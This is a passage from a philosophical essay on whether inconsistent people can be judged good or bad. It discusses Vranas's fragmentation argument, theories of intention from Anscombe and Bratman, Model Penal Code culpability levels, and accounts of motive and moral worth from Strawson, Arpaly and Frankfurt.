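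For deplorable acts, Vranas averages 64% (Milgram) and 100% (Stanford) to get p = 82%. He sets k at 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, so about 90% of people would act deplorably in many situations. For admirable acts, he averages 62.5% (the electrocution) and 76% (a staged theft) to get p = 69%, and sets k at 85%, so 81% of people would act admirably in many situations. Since 90% and 81% add up to 171%, at least 71% of people must be in both groups, and these people are fragmented.

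The result depends heavily on the inputs for deplorable behaviour. The table shows the results with different inputs, keeping his 81% for admirable acts. The second and fourth rows assume that half of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, and that they obeyed as often as those who didn't.

| Inputs | Average share acting deplorably (p) | Share who would do so in many situations | Minimum share fragmented |
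|---|---|---|---|
| Vranas's own | 82% | 90% | 71% |
| Half of Milgram's participants believed | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Stanford left out | 64% | 78% | 59% |
| Both changes | 40% | 57% | 38% |

The values of k are guesses too. With k at its maximum of 100% for both kinds of act, Vranas's inputs guarantee only 51%. So the first premise still holds after one serious correction, but not after two. It also depends on psychologists being able to keep inventing situations that bring out the worst in most people, which Vranas thinks they could do with more ingenuity and fewer ethical scruples. He may be right, but two experiments, one of them unsound, are little evidence for that.

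### Three ways of scoring a mixed record

Even if most people are fragmented, showing that they are indeterminate requires a further argument. Vranas considers three ways of judging someone who has done many deplorable and many admirable things, such as a model spouse and parent who is a tyrant to his employees.

On an averaging view, a character evaluation works like a grade point average. Suppose each of the employer's admirable acts scores +3 and each deplorable one −3. If he performs 60 admirable acts and 40 deplorable ones in a year, he averages +0.6, which makes him mildly good. If he then hires more staff and his deplorable acts rise to 90, his average falls to −0.6, which makes him bad, even though he treats each person exactly as before.

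On an impurity view, acting deplorably in many situations is enough to make someone bad, however devoted they are at home, so the employer is bad.

Vranas prefers a consistency view, on which many deplorable acts rule out being good and many admirable acts rule out being bad. The employer is then neither. He isn't in between either, just as a lake with many hot and many cold areas isn't lukewarm. (All this assumes that his tyranny covers many different situations. If he only ever shouts in the Monday meeting, that may count as one recurring situation, and he wouldn't be fragmented.)

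Vranas supports the consistency view with a proof. It starts from the principle that if one person behaves much better than another in many situations and much worse in many others, neither is the better person overall. Imagine a bad man who is cruel wherever the employer is admirable, and neither kind nor cruel everywhere else. The employer behaves much better than him at home and much worse at work, so the employer is not the better person. But anyone who is good or in between is better than every bad person, so the employer is neither good nor in between. Now imagine a good man who is admirable wherever the employer is deplorable, and neutral elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the employer is not worse than him, so the employer is not bad.

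The proof is valid, but the principle it relies on is hard to accept in this case. The employer is devoted to his family and cruel to his staff, while the bad man is cruel to his family and merely neutral at work. Most people would probably say that the employer is better, because the difference between the two men is larger at home than at work. Vranas acknowledges that his principle ignores the size of these differences, and defends it by arguing that people who are too different can't be compared. Anyone who favours averaging will reject the principle.

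Vranas also tests each view against extreme cases. The impurity view implies that someone is bad if she does mildly deplorable things in many situations, even if she does extremely admirable things in far more. This is a strong objection, since on Vranas's own figures the view would count nearly everyone as bad. The averaging view implies that a person could commit brutal rapes and murders in many situations and still be good, as long as he did enough good elsewhere. Vranas points out that enough smaller good acts could outweigh a murder even if, as a defender of averaging might reply, no single admirable act is as extreme.

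Vranas admits that the consistency view also has a counterintuitive implication. He imagines "Schitler", a dictator who organises the murder of millions but also does highly admirable things in many different situations. On the consistency view, Schitler is not bad. Vranas says this becomes less implausible once one takes seriously how much good Schitler would have to do. He also offers a compromise on which extremely deplorable conduct in many situations does make a person bad, and every other fragmented person is indeterminate. His conclusion about most people would still stand, since hardly anyone is like Schitler.

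But the compromise helps the averaging view just as much. One could say that people who do extreme evil in many situations are bad, and judge everyone else by the balance of their acts. Vranas's murderer case doesn't count against this view. His only objection to it is that someone who acts deplorably in many situations could count as good, which he finds implausible. So the second premise rests on that intuition, which seems right about a father who keeps losing his temper and beating his children, though it is less compelling about a woman who would have obeyed Milgram's experimenter but has never met anyone like him.

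Vranas asked 32 psychology students to consider a similar case, in which their best friend would inexcusably refuse to help them in a situation that would probably never arise, such as a flood or a strange experiment. About 81% said this was relevant to their assessment of the friend's character. But Vranas needs the stronger claim that a friend who would refuse is not a good person.

### Replies from defenders of character

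Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the data for the sake of argument but thinks the experiments are poor tests of character traits. They ignore how the participant understood the situation, they include behaviour only marginally relevant to the trait, and they disregard whether the response was the right one, which matters in virtue theory. The second objection counts heavily against the dime study but not against Milgram's, since torturing a stranger is obviously relevant to compassion. The first does apply to Milgram's, since a participant who thought the learner was unharmed wasn't choosing to hurt him.

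Sreenivasan also suggests that character evaluations concern everyday life. People call their friends good because of how they behave in ordinary circumstances, not in wars or mock prisons. Vranas answers that conduct in a war or a plague can be more revealing than conduct on an ordinary day. He also cites experiments in more ordinary settings. In one, a supposed doctor telephoned nurses at two hospitals and told them to give a patient an obviously excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of 22 set out to do it. Anna could easily find herself in this situation. But other researchers could not reproduce the result when they used a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues, so the nurses' obedience may have depended largely on not knowing the drug and having nobody to consult.

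Kamtekar (2004) argues in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* that situationists misunderstand character. They test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as helping, without considering how people reason. In traditional virtue ethics, a person's character is her whole set of motivations, including her desires, her beliefs about the world, and her ultimate goals and values. A virtuous person behaves consistently because these support one another, but that consistency is an achievement. Other people also have characters, but their thinking or motives keep them from behaving consistently.

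This is probably right about what Aristotle and his followers had in mind, and it explains why Anna can care about her mother and still stop phoning. It works less well against Vranas, who can agree that everyone has motivations and still ask whether they add up to a good person, a bad one or neither. He considers someone whose desires are consistently moral but who acts deplorably out of weakness of will, and says that such a person may not be bad but isn't good either. If virtue is as hard to achieve as Kamtekar says, she might have to agree that most people are not good, but she could still say that they belong somewhere on the scale from good to bad.

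### Judging people within narrower limits

Vranas accepts his conclusion and proposes replacing character evaluations with local ones, an idea he takes from Doris. A local evaluation judges a person only on her behaviour in a restricted range of situations. For example, we can call Anna good insofar as she is regularly patient with the people in her care, without inferring much about how she would behave elsewhere. Even calling her a good nurse would be too broad, because people expect a good nurse to stay good when the ward is short of staff or a doctor gives a dangerous order. In later work he argues that observers almost never have enough evidence for more than a local evaluation.

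He thinks local evaluations would also be more useful. Someone who remembers that she can't predict her own behaviour in unfamiliar situations may stay out of dangerous ones, and someone who knows that his wife's kindness depends on circumstances may try to keep the circumstances favourable instead of testing her. He believes people would lose little by giving up the broader judgments, since a son can still love his mother if she is good in the ways that matter to him.

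It is hard to say how narrow the range should be. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Doris never properly explains what counts as one situation, and Vranas has the same problem. "Good to her husband" is true of Anna on some evenings and false on others. "Good to her husband when she is rested and he asks only once" may be true, but it describes so little that nobody would rely on it for much. Vranas concedes that moods can undermine even local evaluations, and claims only that local evaluations are usually better justified than judgments of a whole character.

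Vranas's argument depends on judgments of single acts. To call anyone fragmented, he must first decide that certain acts are deplorable and others admirable, and he says that this can depend on the agent's motives, intentions and beliefs. The participant who gave a 300-volt shock believing it was real did something different from the one who was sure it was fake, even if neither has a character that can be summed up.

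## Judging a single act by its intention

Judgments of single acts are easier to defend than judgments of character, and Vranas had to make them before he could call anyone fragmented. Anna hid her husband's car keys at a party to stop him from driving drunk. If she leaves them on the table at the next party because she is tired of arguing, that doesn't change what she was trying to do at the first one. But if intentions require a person's aims to be broadly coherent, she could still have had no intention at all, and philosophers disagree about how much coherence is required.

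### The question "why are you doing that?"

According to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional if one can sensibly ask the agent "why are you doing that?", in the sense of "why" that calls for a reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, since it starts from a question people ask each other rather than from mental states.

The question "Why?" doesn't apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", or says the movement was involuntary, like the leg jerk people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. It still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it", so someone who doodles during a meeting for no particular reason is doodling intentionally.

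The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose that when Anna hides the keys, the drawer squeaks and wakes a child upstairs. She can say why she is hiding the keys, but if asked why she is waking the child, she would say she didn't know she was. In Anscombe's own example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, in order to fill a house's water tank, in order to poison the people inside. Each description gives the intention behind the one before it, and the last gives the intention of the whole act.

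On this view an intention is not an extra inner event that accompanies the movement, and what someone is plainly doing is often what they intend. This helps when people invent reasons for what they did, as research on habit suggests they may. An observer who doubts what Anna says about the keys can still see her hide them. Intention also sets a standard that the act can fail to meet. Anscombe imagines a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

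Anscombe requires some chains of reasons, but they need not all end in the same aim. She criticises an argument she finds in Aristotle that all of a man's actions must have a single final end. A series of "what for?" questions stops when the agent says what is desirable about the thing he wants, and many different things can be desirable. So Anna's answers on the ward and at home need not share an aim.

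### Plans without a ranking

Anscombe's test works best for acts under way, while Michael Bratman gives more weight to intentions for the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he objects to reducing an intention to a mixture of desires and beliefs, because "we are planning creatures" who often settle in advance what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he treats an intention as a commitment that people tend to keep without reconsidering it, and that they use in reasoning about what to do next.

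Bratman thinks rational intentions must be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. If Anna intends to phone her mother at six on Sunday, and also intends to work a shift from five to nine during which she knows she can't phone, she must change one of these intentions. He also thinks that someone who intends an end must intend whatever she believes is necessary for it. If Anna's mother has a new number, Anna must intend to get it or give up the call.

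Neither demand requires a complete ranking of outcomes. Donald Davidson had come to identify an intention with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable. Bratman replied that people can choose even when they know that neither option is better. A donkey between two identical bales of hay can pick one. Thornley's chooser, who prefers neither the Fabergé egg nor the wedding album, can pick the album, and she then has a definite intention to take it. On Bratman's account, she can't rationally intend to take both while knowing that she can have only one.

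Even these demands may be too strict. Someone might enter two competitions, hoping to win either one but knowing that the rules forbid winning both. Bratman says that she intends only to try for each prize. Critics answer that she intends to win each, and that inconsistent intentions can be acceptable when there is a good reason for them. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any such requirements exist beyond the ordinary reasons for acting.

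Anscombe describes a weaker minimum requirement. Someone who does one thing to bring about another can't also accept that the first won't lead to the second. If Anna knows her husband has a spare key in his pocket and will use it, she can't be hiding the other key to stop him from driving, though she may be hiding it to make a point.

### How irrational someone can be and still have aims

Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave a more general reason for thinking that aims require some rationality. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, using only her words and behaviour. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If her words and behaviour can't be made to fit that assumption, the interpreter has no grounds for concluding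 that she has strange aims rather than none. Dennett described what he calls the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. On his view, roughly, something has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behaviour.

On both views, a sufficiently incoherent creature would have no intentions to judge. Neither philosopher gave a threshold for incoherence, so the best one can do is test ordinary human cases.

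The intentions of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students are easy to identify. A student picks the safe bet, and an hour later asks a higher price for the long shot. An observer can tell that he wants the better bet the first time and a good price the second. His answers contradict each other only if he understood the odds, wanted money and meant what he said, so calling him inconsistent already assumes a good deal of rationality. An observer can also see what Anna wants from each swap of flats, even though her preferences form a circle. Choi and colleagues' simulated people do fall below the floor, because they picked points at random and had no reason to choose one over another.

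Weakness of will is harder, since the conflict arises within one act. A man concludes that he ought to quit smoking and lights a cigarette anyway. If intending an action means judging it to be best, he seems to contradict himself. Davidson tried to avoid this by distinguishing what the man judges best in light of all the considerations he has in mind from what he judges best without qualification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few people found this convincing. But this is a problem for Davidson's theory of intention, and no reason to doubt that the man meant to light the cigarette.

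Ordinary inconsistency does matter for intentions that last for months. Anna resolved in January to phone every Sunday. If she wrote the calls in her diary and turned down an invitation so that she could make one of them, she had an intention and later lost it. If she did nothing and gave up on the first busy Sunday, it is less clear that she ever had more than a wish, because on Bratman's account an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. So how long an intention must stay steady depends on the length of the project, and hiding keys takes only a few seconds.

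### One injury, four states of mind

Criminal courts routinely judge single acts, and they have had to define the states of mind they look for. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published a model statute called the *Model Penal Code*. Its four levels of culpability were meant to replace words such as "maliciously", which, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, have no fixed meaning. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

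Suppose a driver knocks a cyclist off his bicycle and breaks his leg. The injury is the same in each row of the table, which runs from most to least culpable.

| Level | What the driver does | What makes it that level |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Steers at the cyclist to hurt him | Injuring him is the driver's conscious object |
| Knowingly | Forces his way through a gap that he can see is too narrow, because he is late | He is aware that an injury is practically certain |
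| Recklessly | Overtakes on a blind bend, aware that someone may be there | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Negligently | Reads a message and never thinks about cyclists | He should be aware of such a risk and isn't |

For recklessness and negligence, the driver must also fall grossly short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

None of these definitions refers to what the driver wanted an hour before or would want the next day. If he steers at the cyclist in a rage that passes in five seconds, he has acted purposely, even if he is a cyclist himself and has never hurt anyone.

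Suppose Anscombe's pumper knows that the water is poisoned, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer doesn't mark the poisoning as intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he doesn't intend to. Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally, and a legislature can decide how severely to punish knowing poisoning.

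The bottom two rows have little to do with intention. Both drivers were probably just trying to get home. People blame them for how they handled a risk, and the negligent driver didn't have the risk in mind. So we can judge a single act without knowing the agent's long-term goals, but the intention isn't always what deserves blame.

### Sleepwalkers and creatures of habit

Some movements have no intention behind them. Under the Code, reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep or hypnosis are not voluntary acts, and nobody is guilty of an offence without a voluntary act or a culpable failure to act. A driver who hits the cyclist during an unforeseen seizure has committed no crime. If he knew he was prone to seizures, a prosecutor could point to his decision to drive, because his conduct need only include one voluntary act.

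The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) is an extreme example. One night in May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to the house of his parents-in-law, with whom he was on excellent terms, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had killed two people. Five experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, the prosecution didn't contradict them, and the jury acquitted him of murder. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal, reasoning that a criminal act must be voluntary and that Parks had not acted voluntarily because he was in a state lawyers call automatism.

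Parks's behaviour looked purposeful because he found his way to a particular house, and an observer might have predicted his route well by assuming that he wanted to get there. If the experts were right, however, he had no reasons to give for what he was doing, so he fails Anscombe's test, and a pattern in someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of intention on its own.

Habitual acts fall between Anna's act with the keys and Parks's drive. Roughly a fifth of daily acts may start from habit without the person intending them, so it would be a problem if none of them could be judged. The Code counts a movement as voluntary if it results from the actor's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". Anscombe's question lets us distinguish habitual acts in more detail. Suppose Anna is driving to her job at the hospital while thinking about dinner. Asked why she is turning left,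 she would readily say that she is going to work, so she is turning left intentionally. On her day off, she sets out for a friend's house but turns left out of habit. Asked why she is driving to the hospital, she would say that she hadn't realised she was. She is still driving intentionally, but she isn't driving to the hospital intentionally.

Bratman's theory fits habitual acts less well, because people rarely plan them at the time. He accepts that some spontaneous acts may be intentional even if the agent has no intention to do them. Most habitual acts seem open to judgment whether or not the agent has such an intention. If Anna snaps at her husband out of habit, she presumably knows that she is snapping, and saying "I don't know why I did it" doesn't excuse her.

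### What courts infer from a person's other acts

American courts treat character and habit differently as evidence. Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) generally bars a prosecutor from using a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, she can't argue that a driver steered at a cyclist because he is a violent man. The committee that drafted the rule quoted a California commission's view that character evidence is "of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial", because jurors may reward a good man or punish a bad one regardless of what he did.

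This is not a legal endorsement of situationism, because a defendant in a criminal case may offer evidence of his own good character, and the prosecutor may then rebut it. The committee also admitted that the rule was based more on history and experience than on logic.

The rule does allow evidence of other acts for other purposes, including to prove intent or the absence of a mistake. If the driver had tried to run down the same cyclist a week earlier, the jury might hear about it, unless the judge thought it would prejudice them too much. The verdict would still be only about the later act, but the earlier attack would help show what the driver was trying to do.

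Courts admit evidence of habit more readily than evidence of character. The committee note to Rule 406, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), quotes a legal treatise that defines a habit as a regular response to a specific, repeated situation, such as always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. Such acts can become semi-automatic, and lawyers generally agree that they are good evidence of what someone did. Courts apply the definition strictly. In a 1964 case, a man accused of larceny wanted witnesses to testify to his religious habits, to show that he had been at home observing the Sabbath. The trial court excluded the testimony and the appeal court agreed, partly because religious observance is a matter of choice, which made it doubtful that he observed it invariably.

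### Whether a generous act needs a generous person

Many virtue ethicists would object that a single act can't be judged alone. Aristotle held that a virtuous act must come from a firm and unchangeable character. On that view, Anna's gift to the hospice is generous only if she is a generous person. She probably isn't, because she gives when the leaflet shows a face but not when it shows numbers.

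Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, call this the dependence thesis. The main critic they discuss is Thomas Hurka, who thinks it conflicts with how people ordinarily talk. If you see someone kick a dog for the pleasure of hurting it, you call the kick vicious without adding "provided that he has a stable disposition to kick dogs". Hurka also imagines a committee refusing a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade, because nobody could tell whether this was in character. Such a refusal would be absurd and offensive.

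Luvisotto and Roessler accept that these examples count against the traditional version, but they defend a looser one. They think it would be no less strange for the committee to award the medal while stating for the record that it wasn't implying the soldier was brave, because a brave act shows that the person has at least some bravery. On their version, an act counts as generous only if generosity has some foothold in the agent's outlook, meaning the kinds of facts she treats as reasons. The foothold can be fragile, limited to certain contexts, and short-lived.

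They give two arguments that judgments of acts depend on judgments of people. Suppose you are sure that a friend isn't vicious, and you see him kick a dog, apparently for fun. You would hesitate to call the kick vicious, and would wonder whether he felt threatened or whether you knew him as well as you thought. The second argument is about explanation. Someone with equally good reasons to accept and to refuse a job accepts it for the higher salary. The salary doesn't fully explain her choice, since she could have cited the heavier teaching load if she had refused. It helps to know that she is a little greedy. If people need to know someone's character to understand why she acted, they need to know it to judge the act.

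The story about the friend has a simpler explanation. His record is evidence about whether he kicked the dog for fun, and it makes you doubt that he did, just as a reliable friend's denial makes you doubt a rumour. Once you are certain that he did, the kick is vicious whatever he was like before. The job example is better, but Luvisotto and Roessler leave open whether character is needed to explain every action or only close decisions like this one. Even where character is needed, a passing streak of greed would be enough.

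The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. If the foothold can be as brief as the act, the looser thesis allows Anna's gift to be generous, as Hurka wanted to say. If it had to last longer, the objection about the medal would apply again. Neither side gives a reason to withhold judgment on a single act because the agent is inconsistent.

### How little one act predicts

Luvisotto and Roessler agree with Hurka that one generous act is not adequate evidence of a stable disposition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of kind people and 50% of unkind people would stop to help a stranger pick up her papers. If we think Anna is equally likely to be kind or unkind and then see her help, we should raise the probability that she is kind only from 50% to 58% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). Where the situation moves nearly everyone to help, the probability stays closer to 50%.

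Rarer acts are more informative. If 10% of cruel people would kick a dog for pleasure at some point, and only 0.1% of others would, then seeing someone do it should raise an observer's confidence that the person is cruel from 50% to 99%. But this shows only one kind of cruelty, and the same person may be gentle with their children.

The judges in Parks's case had to separate what he had done from the risk that he would attack someone again. That risk had some bearing on whether his sleepwalking counted as a disease of the mind, and they thought it was remote. Two of them still wanted the trial judge to consider ordering him to keep the peace. The majority refused, partly because nobody had shown probable grounds to expect further violence from him.

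## Judging the motive behind an act

Two people can do the same thing with the same intention and deserve different judgments. Anna might hide her drunk husband's car keys to stop him from driving, and do it either out of fear or to humiliate him. Once sober, he would probably care a good deal which it was. Philosophers call this a difference in the quality of her will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses. A passing motive might count as good or ill will. But perhaps it counts only if Anna would stand by it, or if it runs deep in her, and either condition would require her to be more stable than a passing motive does.

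### What resentment responds to

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher Strawson (1963) observes that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Similarly, if someone's plan happens to benefit you, you have no reason for gratitude unless he meant you to benefit. Strawson calls responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They are responses to the attitudes that other people show towards us, and when someone is deliberately rude, the attitude is most of the injury.

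He then asks what makes resentment fade, and finds that pleas on someone's behalf work in very different ways. Suppose Anna has scalded a visitor with a cup of tea:

| Plea | What it claims | What happens to the visitor's resentment |
|---|---|---|
| "She didn't see you there" | The injury is compatible with good will | It goes, but Anna still answers for what she does |
| "She wasn't herself" | She acted under abnormal strain, or under hypnosis | It goes or shrinks for this act |
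| "She's only a child" or "She's deluded" | Ordinary demands for good will don't suit her | The visitor stops seeing her as someone to resent |

Philosophers usually call the first kind of plea an excuse and the other two exemptions. People who accept a lasting exemption take what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They think about how to treat, train, manage or avoid the person. They may pity or even love her, but they can't quarrel or reason with her. Strawson adds that we can also take this attitude toward normal adults, for instance to escape the strains of a relationship, but not for long.

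None of this requires anybody to have permanent aims, not even forgiveness. In Strawson's account, someone who asks to be forgiven admits that her attitude deserved resentment and disowns it for the future, "or at least for the immediate future". So Anna can sincerely ask her husband to forgive her for snapping, even if they both suspect she will snap again next month.

### Whether an incoherent person has an excuse

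Anna's inconsistency doesn't excuse her, because an excuse has to show that the injury was compatible with good will, and her patience on the ward is no evidence that she meant the snap kindly. "She wasn't herself" works as an excuse only if something unusual has happened. Strawson explains that we discount what people do under abnormal stress because we normally deal with them under normal stress. Her husband might overlook a sharp word on the night a patient died, but if she snaps on most ordinary evenings, that is how she behaves under normal stress.

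It is harder to say whether incoherence could exempt someone. Strawson was writing about determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens, including what people do. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), takes his central argument to be that no such general thesis could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. The claim that people are goal-incoherent is also a general thesis. If exemptions are for people who are abnormal or immature, a trait nearly everyone shares can't exempt nearly everyone.

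That argument is insufficient. If an illness left everyone deluded, delusion would be normal, but it would still seem unfair to resent people for what they did under its influence. A better reason not to exempt incoherent people is that ordinary incoherence leaves them mostly able to reason with others. For example, most of the men whom Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter interviewed about their bets changed an answer when he argued with them.

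More extreme incoherence could damage this ability. A man's feelings about his neighbour might change several times a day for no reason that he or anyone else can identify. At noon he offers to look after her dog, and at three he wants to hurt it. She could reasonably resent his spite at three, since it is real. But she can't tell from his apology at six how he will feel at nine, and she can't settle a quarrel with him because whatever they agree will soon stop mattering to him. She would probably give up arguing and keep the dog indoors, taking the objective attitude towards him. He becomes exempt by degrees, because giving him reasons has no lasting effect. Anna's circular preferences about flats don't exempt her, so lacking a utility function isn't what exempts him.

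### How Huckleberry Finn can have a good motive

Strawson says little about how to tell which motives amount to good will. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks what makes someone deserve praise for doing the right thing. Two people might give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant suggested it. The gifts are equally welcome, but the second donor deserves less praise because her motive has nothing to do with what makes the gift right. Arpaly makes the same point about Immanuel Kant's example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to protect his reputation. Even if markets always rewarded honesty, so that his motive reliably led him to fair prices, he would still be doing the right thing by a kind of accident.

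Arpaly argues that a wish to do what is right is neither enough nor necessary for an act to deserve moral credit. To show that it isn't enough, she imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do right. He gets no credit for this, since her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong.

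To show that it isn't necessary, Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as his society has taught him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He thinks it over, can't refute the argument, and decides to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak and might as well stay a bad boy.

Whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Huck was just soft-hearted, in which case Arpaly would agree that he did good by accident. But she thinks Huck's days on the raft have made him see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. He even apologises to Jim, which he would never have done if he saw Jim as less than human. If Huck holds back because Jim is a person, he acts for the reason that makes helping Jim right, even though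 he doesn't know that this makes it right.

On this reading, Huck has a good motive and a thoroughly inconsistent outlook, because he acts against his stated principles, his deliberation and his resolution. He would fail a test that required his values to be consistent, but most readers think well of him.

Arpaly does require depth of concern. The stronger the concern that leads to a right act, the more praise the act deserves. She compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, who complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness of will" in which he pitied the regime's victims. Suppose that one evening when he is tired, Goebbels gives in and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Like Huck, he acts out of compassion and against his principles, but he usually suppresses such feelings easily and gives in only because he is exhausted. Huck doesn't have to be exhausted to act on his concern for Jim.

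Arpaly thinks that how deeply a person cares shows, imperfectly, in what she feels and notices and in how much it takes to stop her from acting. One donor keeps giving through a severe depression. Another gives as long as nothing is troubling her. A third gives because a charity called on a Sunday morning and her credit card was within reach of the bed. All three may act for moral reasons, but they care to different degrees. Anna's gift to the hospice is most like the third donor's.

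Blame also depends on motive. Arpaly imagines Jeanne, who is rude to Joseph and hurts him. If she comes from a place where nobody minds being told to shut up, she hurt him by accident. If she is letting off steam after a long day, she is to blame for not caring enough about his feelings. If she enjoys hurting people, she shows ill will, which is worse, other things being equal. A failure to act well shows less indifference when acting well was harder, so stress partly excuses a minor wrong.

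A person can care deeply about something without having cared for long. Arpaly describes a teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. His record is evidence of devotion to his students, but it would count for little if he were just attached to work and would have been as punctual running an unsafe factory staffed by children. A colleague who became devoted to his students a few months ago, after reading a novel about teaching, may care just as much. Observers wait to see whether his devotion lasts only because they can't measure its depth directly.

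Still, a deep concern requires more of a person than an intention does. Calling Huck's concern deep is partly a claim about what he would have done if helping had been harder, which an observer who sees one act can rarely know. The concern must also have been able to withstand some pressure at the time. In some experiments, small changes in circumstance decide whether people help, which suggests that such concern is less common than we assume. Arpaly accepts the experiments and answers that people can differ in how much they care even when their behaviour is a poor guide to it. For example, a corrupt lawyer may return your book more promptly than an activist who has devoted her life to global justice. This seems right, but it makes the judgment harder to check, since an observer can always attribute bad behaviour to circumstances and say that the concern was there all along.

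### The desires a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a different way to decide which motives count. People have desires about their desires. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire for a particular desire to move you to act. His best-known example is the unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a craving that he wishes would not move him. According to the summary in *Frankfurt's Theory*, he thinks that every person has second-order volitions, and he calls a creature without them a wanton, because it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

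Frankfurt introduced these ideas to explain free will, but they also suggest that a motive is truly someone's own only if she endorses it. This fits cases like the addict's and those of people who fight their spiteful impulses. It gives the wrong result for Huck. He endorses turning Jim in and despises the feeling that stops him, so his racist principles would truly be his own, while the feeling that leads him to help Jim would not.

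The view also has a problem with people whose endorsements change. Jeff Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) describes someone who values career a bit more than family while at work, and family a bit more than career at home. Suppose Anna is like this, and one evening she stays late to help a frightened patient and misses dinner with her husband. On the ward she endorses her wish to stay. At home an hour later she wishes it hadn't moved her. If endorsement decides which motives are hers, whether this one is hers depends on when one asks. Counting only endorsement at the time of the act would make Anna's staying her own, but endorsement would then no longer show what she stands for as a whole.

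Arpaly's approach handles this case more easily because it doesn't require deciding whether the real Anna is the one on the ward or the one in the kitchen. Arpaly judges the act by what moved Anna to stay. It reflects well on her if she was moved by the patient's fear, and much less so if she was moved by the ward sister's good opinion. Both may have moved her, and Arpaly allows for mixed motives, comparing them to those of a student who has always wanted to take calculus but was afraid to, and who is half grateful when her degree requires it.

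Some philosophers keep the idea of a real self but locate it in what a person most deeply cares about, even if she doesn't endorse it or know it. This lets them praise Huck. Rudy-Hiller objects in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* by imagining a Huck who has the same deep concern for Jim but overcomes it and turns him in because he thinks he ought to. This Huck seems blameworthy, although his act goes against what he most deeply cares about. So an act can show ill will without reflecting the person's real self.

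A defender could reply that a boy who turns his friend in must care somewhat about property or respectability. Rudy-Hiller answers that a norm can influence someone who doesn't care about it, such as a person who has kept kosher since childhood and realises that the rules mean nothing to her. This is plausible about diet but less obviously true of a boy who hands over his friend, and the less the norm means to him, the more the act looks like a terrible mistake. Rudy-Hiller concedes that this Huck may be less to blame than a wholehearted racist, and that nobody has collected data on how ordinary people judge such cases.

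Even so, the objection helps with the question of whether praise and blame must attach to something stable in a person. If the Huck who turns Jim in is to blame, they need not, because it is enough that he gave too little weight to Jim on this one occasion. Rudy-Hiller quotes David Hume's complaint that actions are "temporary and perishing", which suggests instead that praise and blame must attach to something "durable and constant" in the person.

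Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, argue that more than one kind of motivation affects an act's moral worth. They focus on wrong acts, which philosophers have mostly neglected on this topic. Their view fits ordinary judgments well enough. For example, a vandal might break a window because the owner will suffer or because breaking it is forbidden, and either motive seems to make the act worse.

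### How observers work out a motive

Observers can't see motives, but they can see what makes someone's conduct change. Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, imagines a politician who says that people should help those in need, but who helps only when cameras are present. Her conduct is inconsistent by the standard of kindness but consistent by the standard of self-interest. Kleingeld uses the example to argue against the situationists. She doesn't claim that most people are egoists, and says that calling a real person an egoist would require evidence from many settings.

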